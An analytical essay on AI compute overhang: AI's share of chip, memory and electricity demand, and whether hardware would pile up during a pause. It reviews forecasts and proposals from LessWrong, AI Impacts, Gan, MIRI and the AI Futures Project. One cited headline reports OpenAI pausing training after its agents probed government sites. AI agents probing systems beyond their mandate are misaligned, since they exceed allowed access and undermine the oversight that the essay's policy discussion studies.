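The AI field paid little to develop these resources, but someone always had to pay to adapt them for AI. Nvidia paid for CUDA, Li's group paid people to label ImageNet, and the owners of bitcoin sites pay for new buildings and recover the money from their AI tenants. Adapting the resources generally took years too.

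These similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because people study these six cases only because AI later succeeded. In the same decades, other industries also made many things that turned out to be useless for AI. We can therefore conclude from the cases that other industries' spending sometimes produces what AI needs, but not how often.

### Copies, purchases and sites

The cases differ in whether AI's use of an input leaves less for others. Copying a web page takes nothing from anyone else, but an AI company that buys a chip, a wafer or a megawatt competes with everyone who wants one. This competition matters a great deal when AI companies buy most of the output, though it made no difference when a laboratory bought two gaming cards.

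The cases also differ in how much of the product AI could use. The researchers who trained AlexNet used the whole gaming card. AI companies use TSMC's production lines but need their own chip designs. At a bitcoin site, AI companies mostly want the grid connection and the land.

### AI's share of chip sales

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, and $107.6 billion of it, or 93%, came from data centres. The share was about the same in the previous quarter, when data centres brought in $89.0 billion of $96.2 billion. In fiscal 2012, games brought in about half of the company's revenue.

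Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) divides Nvidia's data-centre revenue by customer. Very large cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, 71% more than a year earlier. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier.

The 93% is an upper limit on AI's share of Nvidia's sales, because some of the chips go to scientists and some are used to rank posts and advertisements. If a tenth of data-centre sales went to ranking, and ranking counted as an adjacent industry, AI's share would be about 84%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true proportion, but no plausible figure would make AI a minor customer again.

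Everything outside data centres, including gaming, brought in $8.2 billion that quarter, twice the whole company's revenue in its 2012 fiscal year. These businesses made up only 7% of the total because the data-centre business has grown so much, not because the gaming market collapsed.

### AI's share of the factories

TSMC's customers are more varied. High-performance computing supplied 68% of the foundry's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. A year earlier, the shares were 57% and 30%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. The dollar amounts below are these shares multiplied by TSMC's total revenue.

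| TSMC revenue | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $18.9 billion | $31.8 billion | +$12.9 billion |
| Smartphones | $9.9 billion | $9.8 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Everything else | $4.3 billion | $5.1 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Total | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion | +$13.6 billion |

Phone makers paid TSMC about as much as they had a year earlier, and high-performance computing accounted for 95% of the growth.

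The 68% also covers chips for PCs and game consoles, so it is not AI's share. TSMC has not given a 2026 figure for AI accelerators alone, but they made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue.

Accelerators' share of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 can still be roughly estimated at between 20% and 40%. Both figures assume that accelerators brought in $6.0 billion a year earlier, or 18% of revenue. The lower figure follows TSMC's January 2026 forecast that this business would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year. At 57%, it would have reached $9.4 billion. The higher figure assumes that accelerators accounted for all of the growth in high-performance computing, which would have brought them to $18.9 billion. The real share is probably well inside that range. Asked in July whether the forecast still held, chief executive C.C. Wei said only that growth was "stronger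 and stronger and stronger".

Most of TSMC's revenue still comes from chips other than AI accelerators, but some of those chips also go into AI data centres. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, had revived demand for CPUs in AI data centres. Including those CPUs and the networking chips would raise AI's share of TSMC's revenue.

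Investment in new factories depends more on AI than current sales do. In July TSMC raised its 2026 budget for factories and equipment from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, citing AI demand, and it kept the higher figure in October. Finance chief Wendell Huang said the budget reflected strong orders expected over the next few years, including for AI agents (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). TSMC spent $13.8 billion on factories and equipment in the third quarter, about 40% more than phone makers paid it for chips.

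*台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October call, shows how closely the company's plans now depend on data centres. Wei told investors that TSMC had sent its own staff to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. He also said that TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached the planned level, but was now building more 3-nanometre factories because demand was strong.

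Phones still create demand for TSMC's newest processes. The 2-nanometre process, which makes both phone and AI chips, supplied 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter, and TSMC reported strong interest from phone designers in A14, the generation due in 2028. AI dominates the expansion of TSMC's factories, but it is one of several sources of demand for its newest processes.

### AI's share of memory

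Computers and phones use two main kinds of memory. DRAM holds the data that a processor is working on, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off. Nearly all HBM, a stacked form of DRAM, goes to AI chips. Ordinary DRAM goes into everything from cheap phones to AI servers, and the makers' sales figures don't separate AI servers from the rest.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. To find these companies' share of memory sales, we have to compare their memory spending with the size of the memory market.

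Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. If 47% of that goes to memory, they will spend $341 billion on it. DRAM sales were $97 billion in the first quarter, about $155 billion in the second and $193 billion in the third. If they rise to about $225 billion in the fourth, the year's total will be around $670 billion. If flash adds another third, the whole memory market will be worth about $890 billion, and the four cloud companies will account for 38% of it.

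That estimate combines figures that don't match exactly. TrendForce probably counts more companies than these four, and AI developers also rent from smaller clouds such as CoreWeave. Both would raise the share. Some of the cloud companies' servers aren't used for AI, which would lower it. A fair guess for AI's share of memory sales is 35% to 50% by value. The share by quantity is probably smaller, because HBM costs more per bit.

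### How AI crowds out phones and PCs

Crowding out happens when one group's purchases raise prices or reduce supply for everyone else. A new memory factory takes years to build, so the supply of memory can't change much within a year. Cloud companies want more memory and can afford to pay more for it, so memory makers shift production lines to server memory. Phone and PC makers compete for what remains, and the price rises until some buyers give up.

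In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue rose by 369% from a year earlier to nearly $200 billion, while the number of bits sold rose by only about 4%, according to Counterpoint Research calculations in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). The average bit therefore cost about four and a half times as much as a year earlier (4.69 / 1.04 = 4.5).

The pressure began with HBM but has spread to ordinary memory, partly because of AI agents. AI systems used to have about four GPUs for every CPU and now have about two, according to Kiến Thức's *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Each extra CPU needs its own ordinary DRAM.

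A standard DRAM chip that holds 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes, cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. A PC with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of them, so the cost of its memory chips rose from about $70 to $384. That adds $314 to the cost of making a computer that may sell for only several hundred dollars.

Device sales fell accordingly. Kiến Thức reports that PC shipments fell by a fifth, from 78.5 million to 62.7 million. Counterpoint found that phone shipments fell about 20% in the third quarter, while phone prices had risen about 20% since the start of the year. If the two changes covered the same period, people would have spent about 4% less on phones in total and got a fifth fewer of them.

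The cheapest products have suffered most because memory makes up a larger part of their cost and their buyers are more sensitive to price. *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) describes a widening gap between premium brands and companies that rely on cheap devices. Some PC makers have put smaller drives in their mass-market models to keep prices down, according to *Serverele AI împing în sus prețurile memoriilor* (Financiarul, 2026), a Romanian report on TrendForce's forecasts.

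Gaming hardware faces a similar problem with graphics memory. Megaobzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года* (2026), a Russian report on the same forecasts, reports that AI chips now account for most of the demand for GDDR7, the newest graphics memory. Memory makers are also phasing out the older GDDR6 and using their most advanced production lines for server memory. Gaming cards therefore compete with AI for both processors and memory.

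Nvidia has a strong reason to put AI customers first, because the same engineers, wafers and memory earn it more when it uses them for data-centre chips. The Information reported in February 2026 that the company had delayed a new gaming card and would release none that year. Nvidia acknowledged that memory was short but did not confirm the delay. Its revenue outside data centres still rose by 42% over the year to October, but this doesn't show that gamers got more cards, because the figure includes more than gaming and higher prices may explain part of the rise.

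Companies have confirmed parts of this story. TSMC told investors in July that rising component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer and other price-sensitive markets, and repeated the warning in October. Micron, one of the three largest DRAM makers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to serve larger customers. Valve, which sells PC games and hardware, said in February 2026 that the shortage had made it reconsider the price and release date of its Steam Machine, a console-like PC.

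The shipment and memory price figures come from analysts, and companies have not confirmed them. Analysts can also be wrong about the cause. Some people delay buying a phone because they are short of money or last year's model is good enough, and TSMC blamed the wider economy as well as prices. But a general slump in demand would have made memory cheaper, so the fall in shipments alongside much higher memory prices suggests that the main cause is competition from AI.

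The shortage does not affect every chip. In July Wei said that demand for TSMC's older processes was not very strong, apart from power-management chips and image sensors. A maker of washing machines or simple toys can still get its processors, but any product that contains DRAM now costs more to build.

It is unclear how long this will last. Suppliers expect memory to stay scarce into 2028 and beyond, but the chairman of the memory company Transcend thinks prices will soon level off.

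### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or about 1.7% of the roughly 28,500 TWh used worldwide. Only part of that was for AI. The International Energy Agency estimated that servers with GPUs and similar chips used about 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024. Even if AI's share had grown to half by 2025, it would have been less than 1% of the world's electricity.

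Data centres account for a larger share of the growth in electricity demand than of total demand. World consumption grew by about 3%, or 850 TWh, in 2025, and data centres accounted for about 70 TWh of that increase, or 8%. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) projects that they will use about 945 TWh in 2030. Their effect on demand differs greatly between countries.

| | Data centres' share of electricity use in 2024 | Average yearly rise in their use to 2030 | Their share of growth in all electricity use |
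|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.5% | 88 TWh | less than 10% |
| United States | more than 4% | 40 TWh | nearly half |
| China | about 1% | 29 TWh | about 6% |

The figure for China in the last column is calculated from the rise of about 500 TWh in the country's electricity use in 2025. The IEA made its projections before the spending increases of 2026, so they may be too low.

China adds so much electricity every year for factories, air conditioning and electric cars that data centres make little difference. American consumption barely grew for more than a decade before the AI boom, so utilities there had little reason to add capacity. A single data centre may be the biggest new customer an American utility has had for years.

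AI buys most of Nvidia's chips, both old and new designs, but only a tiny part of all electricity. It does, however, account for a large part of new grid connections in places where they are scarce. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt around the clock uses 8.8 TWh a year. That is only 0.2% of American electricity consumption, but it is about as much as 800,000 homes use, and it all has to reach a single site.

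Electricity also can't move easily. A chip made in Taiwan can go to any country by air, but spare power in one region can't supply a data centre in another if no line connects them. This is why AI companies pay so much for former bitcoin sites even though the world as a whole has plenty of electricity.

Local opposition can make sites even scarcer, and generating more power would not solve that problem. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted at least 45 American projects, worth $68 billion, that had stalled or faced delays in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kiến Thức. In a September survey by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 11% of people supported building an AI data centre near their home and 65% opposed it.

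### Capital spending in 2026

The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. That was 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet has raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. TrendForce expects spending by the major cloud companies worldwide to rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

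The companies don't publish what they would have spent without AI, so only a crude estimate is possible. The four spent roughly $150 billion in 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out. If that amount had grown by 10% a year, it would have reached $220 billion in 2026, or $311 billion at 20% a year. On those assumptions, AI accounts for 57% to 70% of the planned total. The slower rate seems more realistic because Meta cut its spending in 2023. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses, which it would have built anyway.

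Some of the increase pays for higher prices rather than more equipment, so the growth in spending overstates the growth in compute. If the four companies spend $341 billion on memory at three times the 2025 price per bit, the same memory would have cost $114 billion in 2025. Higher prices would then explain $227 billion of the $315 billion increase. This is probably an overestimate, because nearly half of the memory sold falls under price limits in long-term contracts, according to Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026). Nvidia has also been absorbing higher component costs on existing orders.

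TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is a stronger example of the same point. Suppose the companies spend $100 billion in 2026, with $47 billion going to memory and $53 billion to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150 billion, with $102 billion going to memory and $48 billion to everything else. Spending on everything else, which includes buildings, processors and electrical equipment, would therefore fall by about 9%. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's forecast that its revenue will grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year. Both forecasts can be right only if much of the memory TrendForce counts is inside Nvidia's products, or if cloud companies account for a smaller part of Nvidia's growth.

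### Which inputs no longer fit

Advanced AI chips are the clearest break with the past. In 2012 Nvidia relied on factories that phone companies were helping to fill. AI developers and the cloud companies that serve them buy nearly all advanced AI chips, and their money now also pays for suppliers' capacity in advance. By October 2026 Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It expects to take $203 billion of that in its next fiscal year and $118 billion after that. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia may also give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand faster.

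HBM and advanced packaging don't fit the pattern either, because AI now buys most of the output. TSMC said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth, and that it would welcome competitors who could take some of the work. Training data made to order never fitted the pattern.

Ordinary DRAM has departed from the pattern more recently. Phones, PCs and cars still need it, but demand from AI now sets its price. Memory makers are also signing contracts that commit future sales to large buyers. Micron has signed 26 of these contracts, covering more than 35% of the revenue it expects up to 2030. A phone company that wants cheap memory in 2028 will have to compete with customers who reserved supply in 2026.

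Chip-making processes fit this pattern only in part. Phone and PC companies still buy a large share of advanced wafers and would still want a better process, but they no longer provide the growth that justifies TSMC's budget.

The public web still fits the pattern as far as payment goes. Electricity generation also fits, because nearly all of the world's power stations serve other customers. The large, connected sites that AI needs no longer fit, because former bitcoin miners are now building mainly for AI tenants.

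## Would chips, data and power keep accumulating through a slowdown?

A slowdown in AI would have cost Nvidia almost nothing in 2012, but a severe one now could cost it most of its revenue. The belief that AI would leap ahead after a slowdown rests on four claims:

1. Chips, data and power keep improving or piling up while AI developers buy little.
2. Developers can use them almost at once when the slowdown ends.
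3. Money and skilled people return.
4. AI systems then catch up with where they would have been.

A full leap needs all four conditions to hold, while a partial leap needs less. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of a full leap would be 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or about 24%.

### The search for earlier examples

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies. He examined several hundred graphs from a database of costs and output for 135 technologies and from 21 case studies, most of which tracked record performance. He counted a case as a match if it had a clear trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then rapid growth back towards the old trend because an important input had improved during the pause.

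He found one near match, the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work. Nobody broke it until 1947, and it rose little before 1963. Meanwhile, engine makers had developed the jet engine for military aircraft. Private buyers could get one more easily after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, and the record climbed very fast for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend.

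Even this example took 24 years, which suggests that people don't always adopt an improved input quickly. Heninger thinks somebody might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more. AI developers would have stronger reasons to hurry. But chip makers need money from AI, whereas jet engine makers never needed money from the record-breakers.

Heninger also considered bans that governments or scientists later lifted. Americans drank less after Prohibition, the ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, than before it. That does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though he could not find comparable prices. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences halted all experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. A conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974. Supporters of nuclear power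 hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs to a tenth, back to the level of the 1960s, but they do not predict the far lower costs that the 1960s trend would imply if it had continued to the present.

He concludes that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. His search supports the first point well, but it's weaker evidence about AI, because few technologies have had a ban that ended completely, and even fewer had an input that improved greatly during the ban.

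Heninger also left out pauses that came from within a technology. Particle accelerators, the machines that smash particles together, advanced slowly whenever engineers had nearly exhausted a design and quickly once they had a new one. This is a precedent for a stall in which research yields less, though, as he rightly says, not for a pause imposed by law. Neural networks are another precedent for such a stall. After 2012, once researchers combined better methods with chips that gamers had paid for, the compute of the largest training runs rose more than elevenfold per year. So rapid growth has followed stalls that ended with a better method, but there is almost no record of it following a ban.

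### Would chips improve without AI's money?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that inputs would grow more slowly during a pause, because a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that moves AI forward, including chip research, chip factories, software tools and new researchers. If these all slowed together, there would be much less to catch up with afterward than if only one slowed while the rest piled up. The writer also took the GPU shortage at the time as a sign that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would be even more cautious after losing their largest customers.

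Commenters replied that GPUs had originally come from video games, and that a pause on large training runs would not stop people using existing models. One blamed the shortage on physical limits on how fast things can be built and on Nvidia's near-monopoly. Another expected chip research to continue for a few years anyway, because companies had already committed the money.

The point about games was stronger in 2012, because everything Nvidia sells outside data centres now brings in only about 7% of its revenue. The point about existing models has become stronger, because many more people and companies use them. How much that helps depends on why AI has slowed down.

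One commenter estimated that a three-year pause would make hardware 64 times as fast. The commenter reasoned that Nvidia's GeForce 4090 ran AI models four times as fast as the 3090 before it, so three more generations would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Measured price-performance improves by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4 a year, so after three years a dollar buys 2.2 to 2.7 times as much calculation. The commenter assumed a new generation every year, although Nvidia has usually taken about two years, and treated a speed-up on one kind of work as a gain per dollar.

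The commenter then multiplied the 64 by 64 for better methods and by 8 for bigger budgets, making a training run effectively about 32,000 times as large. The figure for methods is fairly reasonable. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better methods multiply the effect of training compute by about 3.5 a year, or 43 in three years. With that figure and the measured hardware gain, the total is between 750 and 940. That is still a very large increase, but chips contribute less than a factor of three. The rest requires researchers to keep working and budgets to keep doubling throughout the pause, and according to the post, both would slow down.

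### Five years without AI buyers

Suppose AI developers stop buying chips for five years, and that price-performance normally improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the upper end of the measured range. If chip companies kept improving their products just as fast without AI's money, a dollar would buy 1.4<sup>5</sup> = 5.4 times as much calculation at the end.

The opposite assumption is that the rate of improvement falls in proportion to sales. Because improvements compound, the logarithm of the yearly gain shrinks in that proportion, so if a fraction s of sales remains, chips improve by a factor of 1.4<sup>s</sup> a year. If only the 7.1% of Nvidia's revenue from outside data centres remained, chips would improve by a factor of 1.024 a year, or 1.13 over five years.

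Without a stop, the growth would have been much larger. The compute of the biggest training systems has recently grown by a factor of about 3.55 a year, mostly because companies spent more. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 560. The last column of the table shows how long this trend would take to match the gain from five years of better chips.

| Share of chip sales that remains | Gain per dollar in one year | Gain per dollar in five years | Time the recent trend would need |
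|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, or funding does not matter | 1.40 times | 5.4 times | 16 months |
| 50% | 1.18 times | 2.3 times | 8 months |
| 25% | 1.09 times | 1.5 times | 4 months |
| 7.1% | 1.02 times | 1.13 times | 5 weeks |

The first and last rows are bounds, not forecasts. The last is probably too low. Nvidia's business outside data centres earns twice as much in a quarter as the whole company did in all of fiscal 2012, when its chips were improving by about 1.3 times a year. Phone and PC companies would keep paying for better processes at TSMC. Prices would also fall. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, and a return to its 2012 level would let a dollar buy 1.9 times as much. That gain could happen only once, though, and Nvidia could raise prices again when its customers returned.

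The first row may be too high even if chip sales only stopped growing. Some forecasters expect each improvement to take more engineers and more money than the last, so flat sales would mean flat research budgets and soon hardly any progress. Others answer that the number of transistors on a chip has already mostly stopped growing, and that calculation per dollar kept rising anyway as engineers found other savings, most recently in packaging.

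Nvidia's history favours the more optimistic view, because its GPUs kept improving between fiscal 2008 and fiscal 2012 even though its revenue was about $4 billion in both years. But phone makers were spending heavily at TSMC during those years, so only part of the industry had flat sales. No recent period shows what happens when the chip designer and the foundry both stop growing.

Another estimate starts from what the factories can make. If they produce 30% more each year and each square millimetre of chip does 20% more work, total compute grows 1.56 times a year, or about ninefold in five years. That is close to the 1.54 times a year that results if spending grows by 10% a year and compute per dollar grows 1.4 times. But the factory estimate assumes that the foundries keep adding capacity while their biggest customers hesitate.

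### Who would still buy

If research yielded less, people would go on using the models they had, and some industries have hardly begun to use them. One LessWrong commenter expected robotics alone to bring substantial demand for chips without any further advance in AI. However, developers would lose their reason to buy ever larger clusters for training, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of their buying is for that purpose. The middle rows of the table seem the most plausible for this kind of stall.

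A collapse in spending would be much worse for chips, because companies would cut back on running models too. Production would continue at first, because Nvidia has already committed to about $272 billion of components and capacity by early 2028. If its customers disappeared in 2027, it would have to accept goods it could not easily sell or pay to get out of the contracts. Memory makers could move production back to phones and PCs, where supply has been short. Buyers with cash would find bargains, as CoreWeave's founders did when they bought GPUs from struggling cryptocurrency miners in 2018. Equipment would be cheap in the first years of such a stall but would improve little afterwards.

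A legal cap would probably leave the most demand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to build AI more capable than people. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a milder plan. Its simplest option would make AI companies use all their compute to serve customers. A later option would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, work on keeping AI systems under control.

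Under any of these rules, companies would still have a reason to buy chips, perhaps a strong one if they kept gaining customers. Letting chips accumulate would also be more dangerous, because a company could switch many of them from serving customers to training on the day the cap ended. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists among its open questions whether a plan to slow AI should therefore also limit chip stockpiling.

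### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September it announced a wider pause on training its most capable models, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

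These pauses have had no visible effect on industry totals. In Nvidia's quarter to 25 October, which covers most of them, revenue was 20% higher than in the quarter before, and sales to the largest cloud companies rose by 23%. Over the same three months, its commitments to suppliers went from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly because of memory contracts that run for several years. A company that feared a long stall would be unlikely to sign such contracts.

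This is fairly good evidence that short pauses at one or two laboratories do not shrink total orders. It is weak evidence about any single order, because other customers were waiting for every chip that a laboratory might have given up. Much of what Nvidia delivered in the quarter also came from orders placed before the pauses, and a laboratory that stops training for a few weeks can use its chips to serve customers. But a five-year stop would remove the expectation of growth on which Nvidia and its customers base their orders.

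### What would still be there afterwards

A slowdown affects the flow of new chips and the stock of old ones differently. Suppose a company has doubled its chip spending every year, a chip lasts five years, and the company then stops buying. Of every 31 chips it owns at that point, 16 are from the last year, 8 from the year before, and 4, 2 and 1 from the three years before that.

| Years since the last purchase | Share of the chips still working |
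|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | none |

A chip fleet that has grown quickly is mostly young, so without new purchases it would shrink slowly at first and then disappear quickly. After a two-year stall, the company would still have nearly all its chips.

Now suppose the company keeps spending the same amount each year instead of stopping, perhaps to serve customers under a legal cap. Each year it replaces a few old chips with many new ones, which do 1.4 times as much work per dollar as the previous year's. After five years, its fleet can do about ten times as much calculation as at the start. This exceeds the 5.4-fold gain per dollar because most of the company's earlier purchases were so recent that its fleet had not yet grown to match its spending. A substantial overhang can therefore build up under a cap that leaves chip spending flat.

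Buildings last for decades, a grid connection stays with its site, and both become more useful as chips improve. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years while its electrical capacity grew 9.5-fold, so its computing power per megawatt grew about 1.8-fold, or 34% a year. At that rate, a site left empty for five years could hold 4.3 times the computing power it was built for, provided that chip development continued in the meantime.

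The telecom boom of the late 1990s shows how infrastructure can remain useful after a boom ends. Network companies expected internet traffic to grow enormously and laid optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as light, across continents and under oceans. The largest projects, including Global Crossing's and Level 3's, cost roughly $10 billion to $14 billion each. Traffic grew far too slowly to pay for all the fibre, and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Investors lost their money, but the fibre remained in place, and later owners could use it for far less than it had cost to lay.

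Suppose a company laid a fiber-optic cable with 96 strands and attached lasers to only 5 of them, each sending 10 gigabits a second. If lasers sold ten years later can send 100 gigabits a second through the same strands, a new owner who equips all 96 can carry 9,600 gigabits a second instead of 50, without any digging. Using the idle strands multiplies capacity by about 19, and the better lasers multiply it by another 10, for a total increase of 192 times. Phone and internet companies bought those lasers for their own networks, so the equipment kept improving after the boom ended.

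An AI data centre is only partly like that cable. Most of the cost of a fibre network is digging and laying the cable. A megawatt of AI data centre costs $8 million to $15 million to build, but it holds perhaps 700 H100s, which cost $21 million at $30,000 each. So about 60% to 70% of the total goes on chips that last around five years. If AI spending collapsed as telecom spending did, the sites would survive, but most of the investment would be lost.

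Text adds less than either, because the public web grows so slowly.

### Coming back

Laboratories can acquire some of these inputs quickly. They can rent GPUs within months, and a laboratory that has been serving customers through a cap would already own a fleet of them. Adapting that fleet for training takes engineering work, as Meta learned with its first large clusters. Chips designed only to run finished models would help little.

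Another objection in the LessWrong post is that some of the work has to happen in order. A team needs the results of one large run to plan the next, and it can't discover a larger cluster's problems until it has the cluster. If much of the work of scaling up is sequential, the unused inputs may take nearly as long to use up as they would have without a pause.

Money is harder to predict. Investors who left because of a ban or a bust could return quickly if the prospects improved, but a ban would have to end first. Heninger expects legislators would probably extend even a ban meant to be temporary. All or most of the majority that passed it is still there when it comes up for renewal, and the companies that oppose it have less money than before. Legislators also get more credit for new rules than for repeals. Laws that expire on a fixed date would make a sudden end more likely, but they are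 uncommon.

People might not leave in large numbers. One LessWrong commenter thought a pause would deter newcomers only if it lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to go on longer. The commenter is surely right that a one-year pause would scare off few researchers, but the full claim seems too strong. Students choose their subjects years ahead, and Symbolics' engineers were moving to other work within a year of the 1987 slump.

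Another commenter pointed out that while the leading laboratories wait, smaller companies can learn most of what those laboratories know. More competitors would then start from the same position when research resumes, and investors might fund them for that reason.

### Would capability catch up?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. In one, AI has an underlying curve of progress, and a laboratory returns to it as soon as a pause ends. In the other, the laboratory resumes from where it stopped, so a two-year pause leaves it permanently two years behind. The truth lies between them, and the post suggests estimating where by considering how much worse than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. The worse that model would have been, the more progress depends on things other than compute, which a pause may also delay.

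AI also helps produce its own inputs. Working systems bring in revenue, attract staff, speed up research and generate data about how people use them. A laboratory that stops improving its models loses some of each, so a complete catch-up is unlikely, according to the post.

Whitfill and colleagues offer a way to estimate the shortfall. They study the time horizon used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute and the quality of the methods, and that laboratories find better methods by running experiments, which also take compute. From these assumptions and the steady growth of both horizons and compute from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth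 rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

They checked one part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. A single slope relating compute to horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how the developers trained them. But the largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts, and two families are a small sample. The theory also leaves out the possibility of AI systems speeding up research without more compute, which would weaken the link.

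If the link holds, the compute gains in the table above can be converted into progress. A 5.4-fold gain would bring about as much improvement as 16 months of the old trend, once methods had caught up with the larger machines. A laboratory that returned after five years with its old budget would recover 16 of the 60 months it had missed, or about five weeks if chips had barely improved. To recover all 60 months at once, it would need about 104 times its old budget (560 / 5.4), so most of any leap has to come from higher spending.

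A laboratory could also resume its research with much more compute. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a company that delays its most dangerous work by a year and makes up for the delay with growing compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months regardless of the rules, so it quadruples in a year. A company that normally gives half of its compute to research on stronger models can then follow the same path a year later with one eighth of its compute, leaving the rest for safety research or customers.

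The paper uses this to argue that a delay can sacrifice little. In its main scenario, which takes its figures from the AI Futures Project, the company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then repeats the original 18-month path with the research share at one eighth. The chance of a catastrophe (an irreversible loss of control over AI) falls from 75% to 8%, provided that safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Gan says the scenario's numbers are judgments, not estimates.

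The result depends heavily on the assumption that compute doubles every six months. The original path ends with eight times the starting compute, half of it used for research, so by month 30 the delayed company needs four times its starting compute for research alone. With compute doubling every six months, it has 32 times the starting amount and needs only an eighth of that for research. If its compute grew by a factor of only 1.4 a year, it would have 2.3 times the starting amount, which is too little to follow the path even if it stopped serving customers. Gan lists the compute assumption among the paper's limits. The assumption fits a single company that pauses while the rest of the industry keeps buying, but not a stall that affects every buyer.

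Gan also gives an unusual reason to welcome an overhang. In the model, part of the danger comes from the months a powerful system spends in use, and a company with spare compute passes through the dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, but a pause that began after month 12.8 would raise it. The benefit disappears if rushing makes each step more dangerous, which is what people who worry about overhang usually fear.

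### Overhang as an argument against pausing

The AI Futures Project, which favours slowing AI down, takes that worry seriously. It compares the unused compute under an international agreement to "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast advance if the agreement fell apart. More compute would accumulate the longer the agreement lasted, so the group has proposed a scheme it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It worries less about a pause in the United States alone, because it estimates that China would catch up in about a year, and little hardware would be added in that time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Gan cites, also counts a compute overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

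Some people go further and conclude that AI should advance as fast as it can, so that no large stock of unused hardware builds up. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made this case in 2023. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject it in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that using all the hardware does not guarantee gradual change, because intelligence seems to have thresholds. A system that needed much of the world's compute to run might discover methods that let a thousand copies run on the same machines. Once a large model was trained, the hardware that trained it could also run many copies of it. They add that Altman's argument looks hollow because he went on to build far more hardware.

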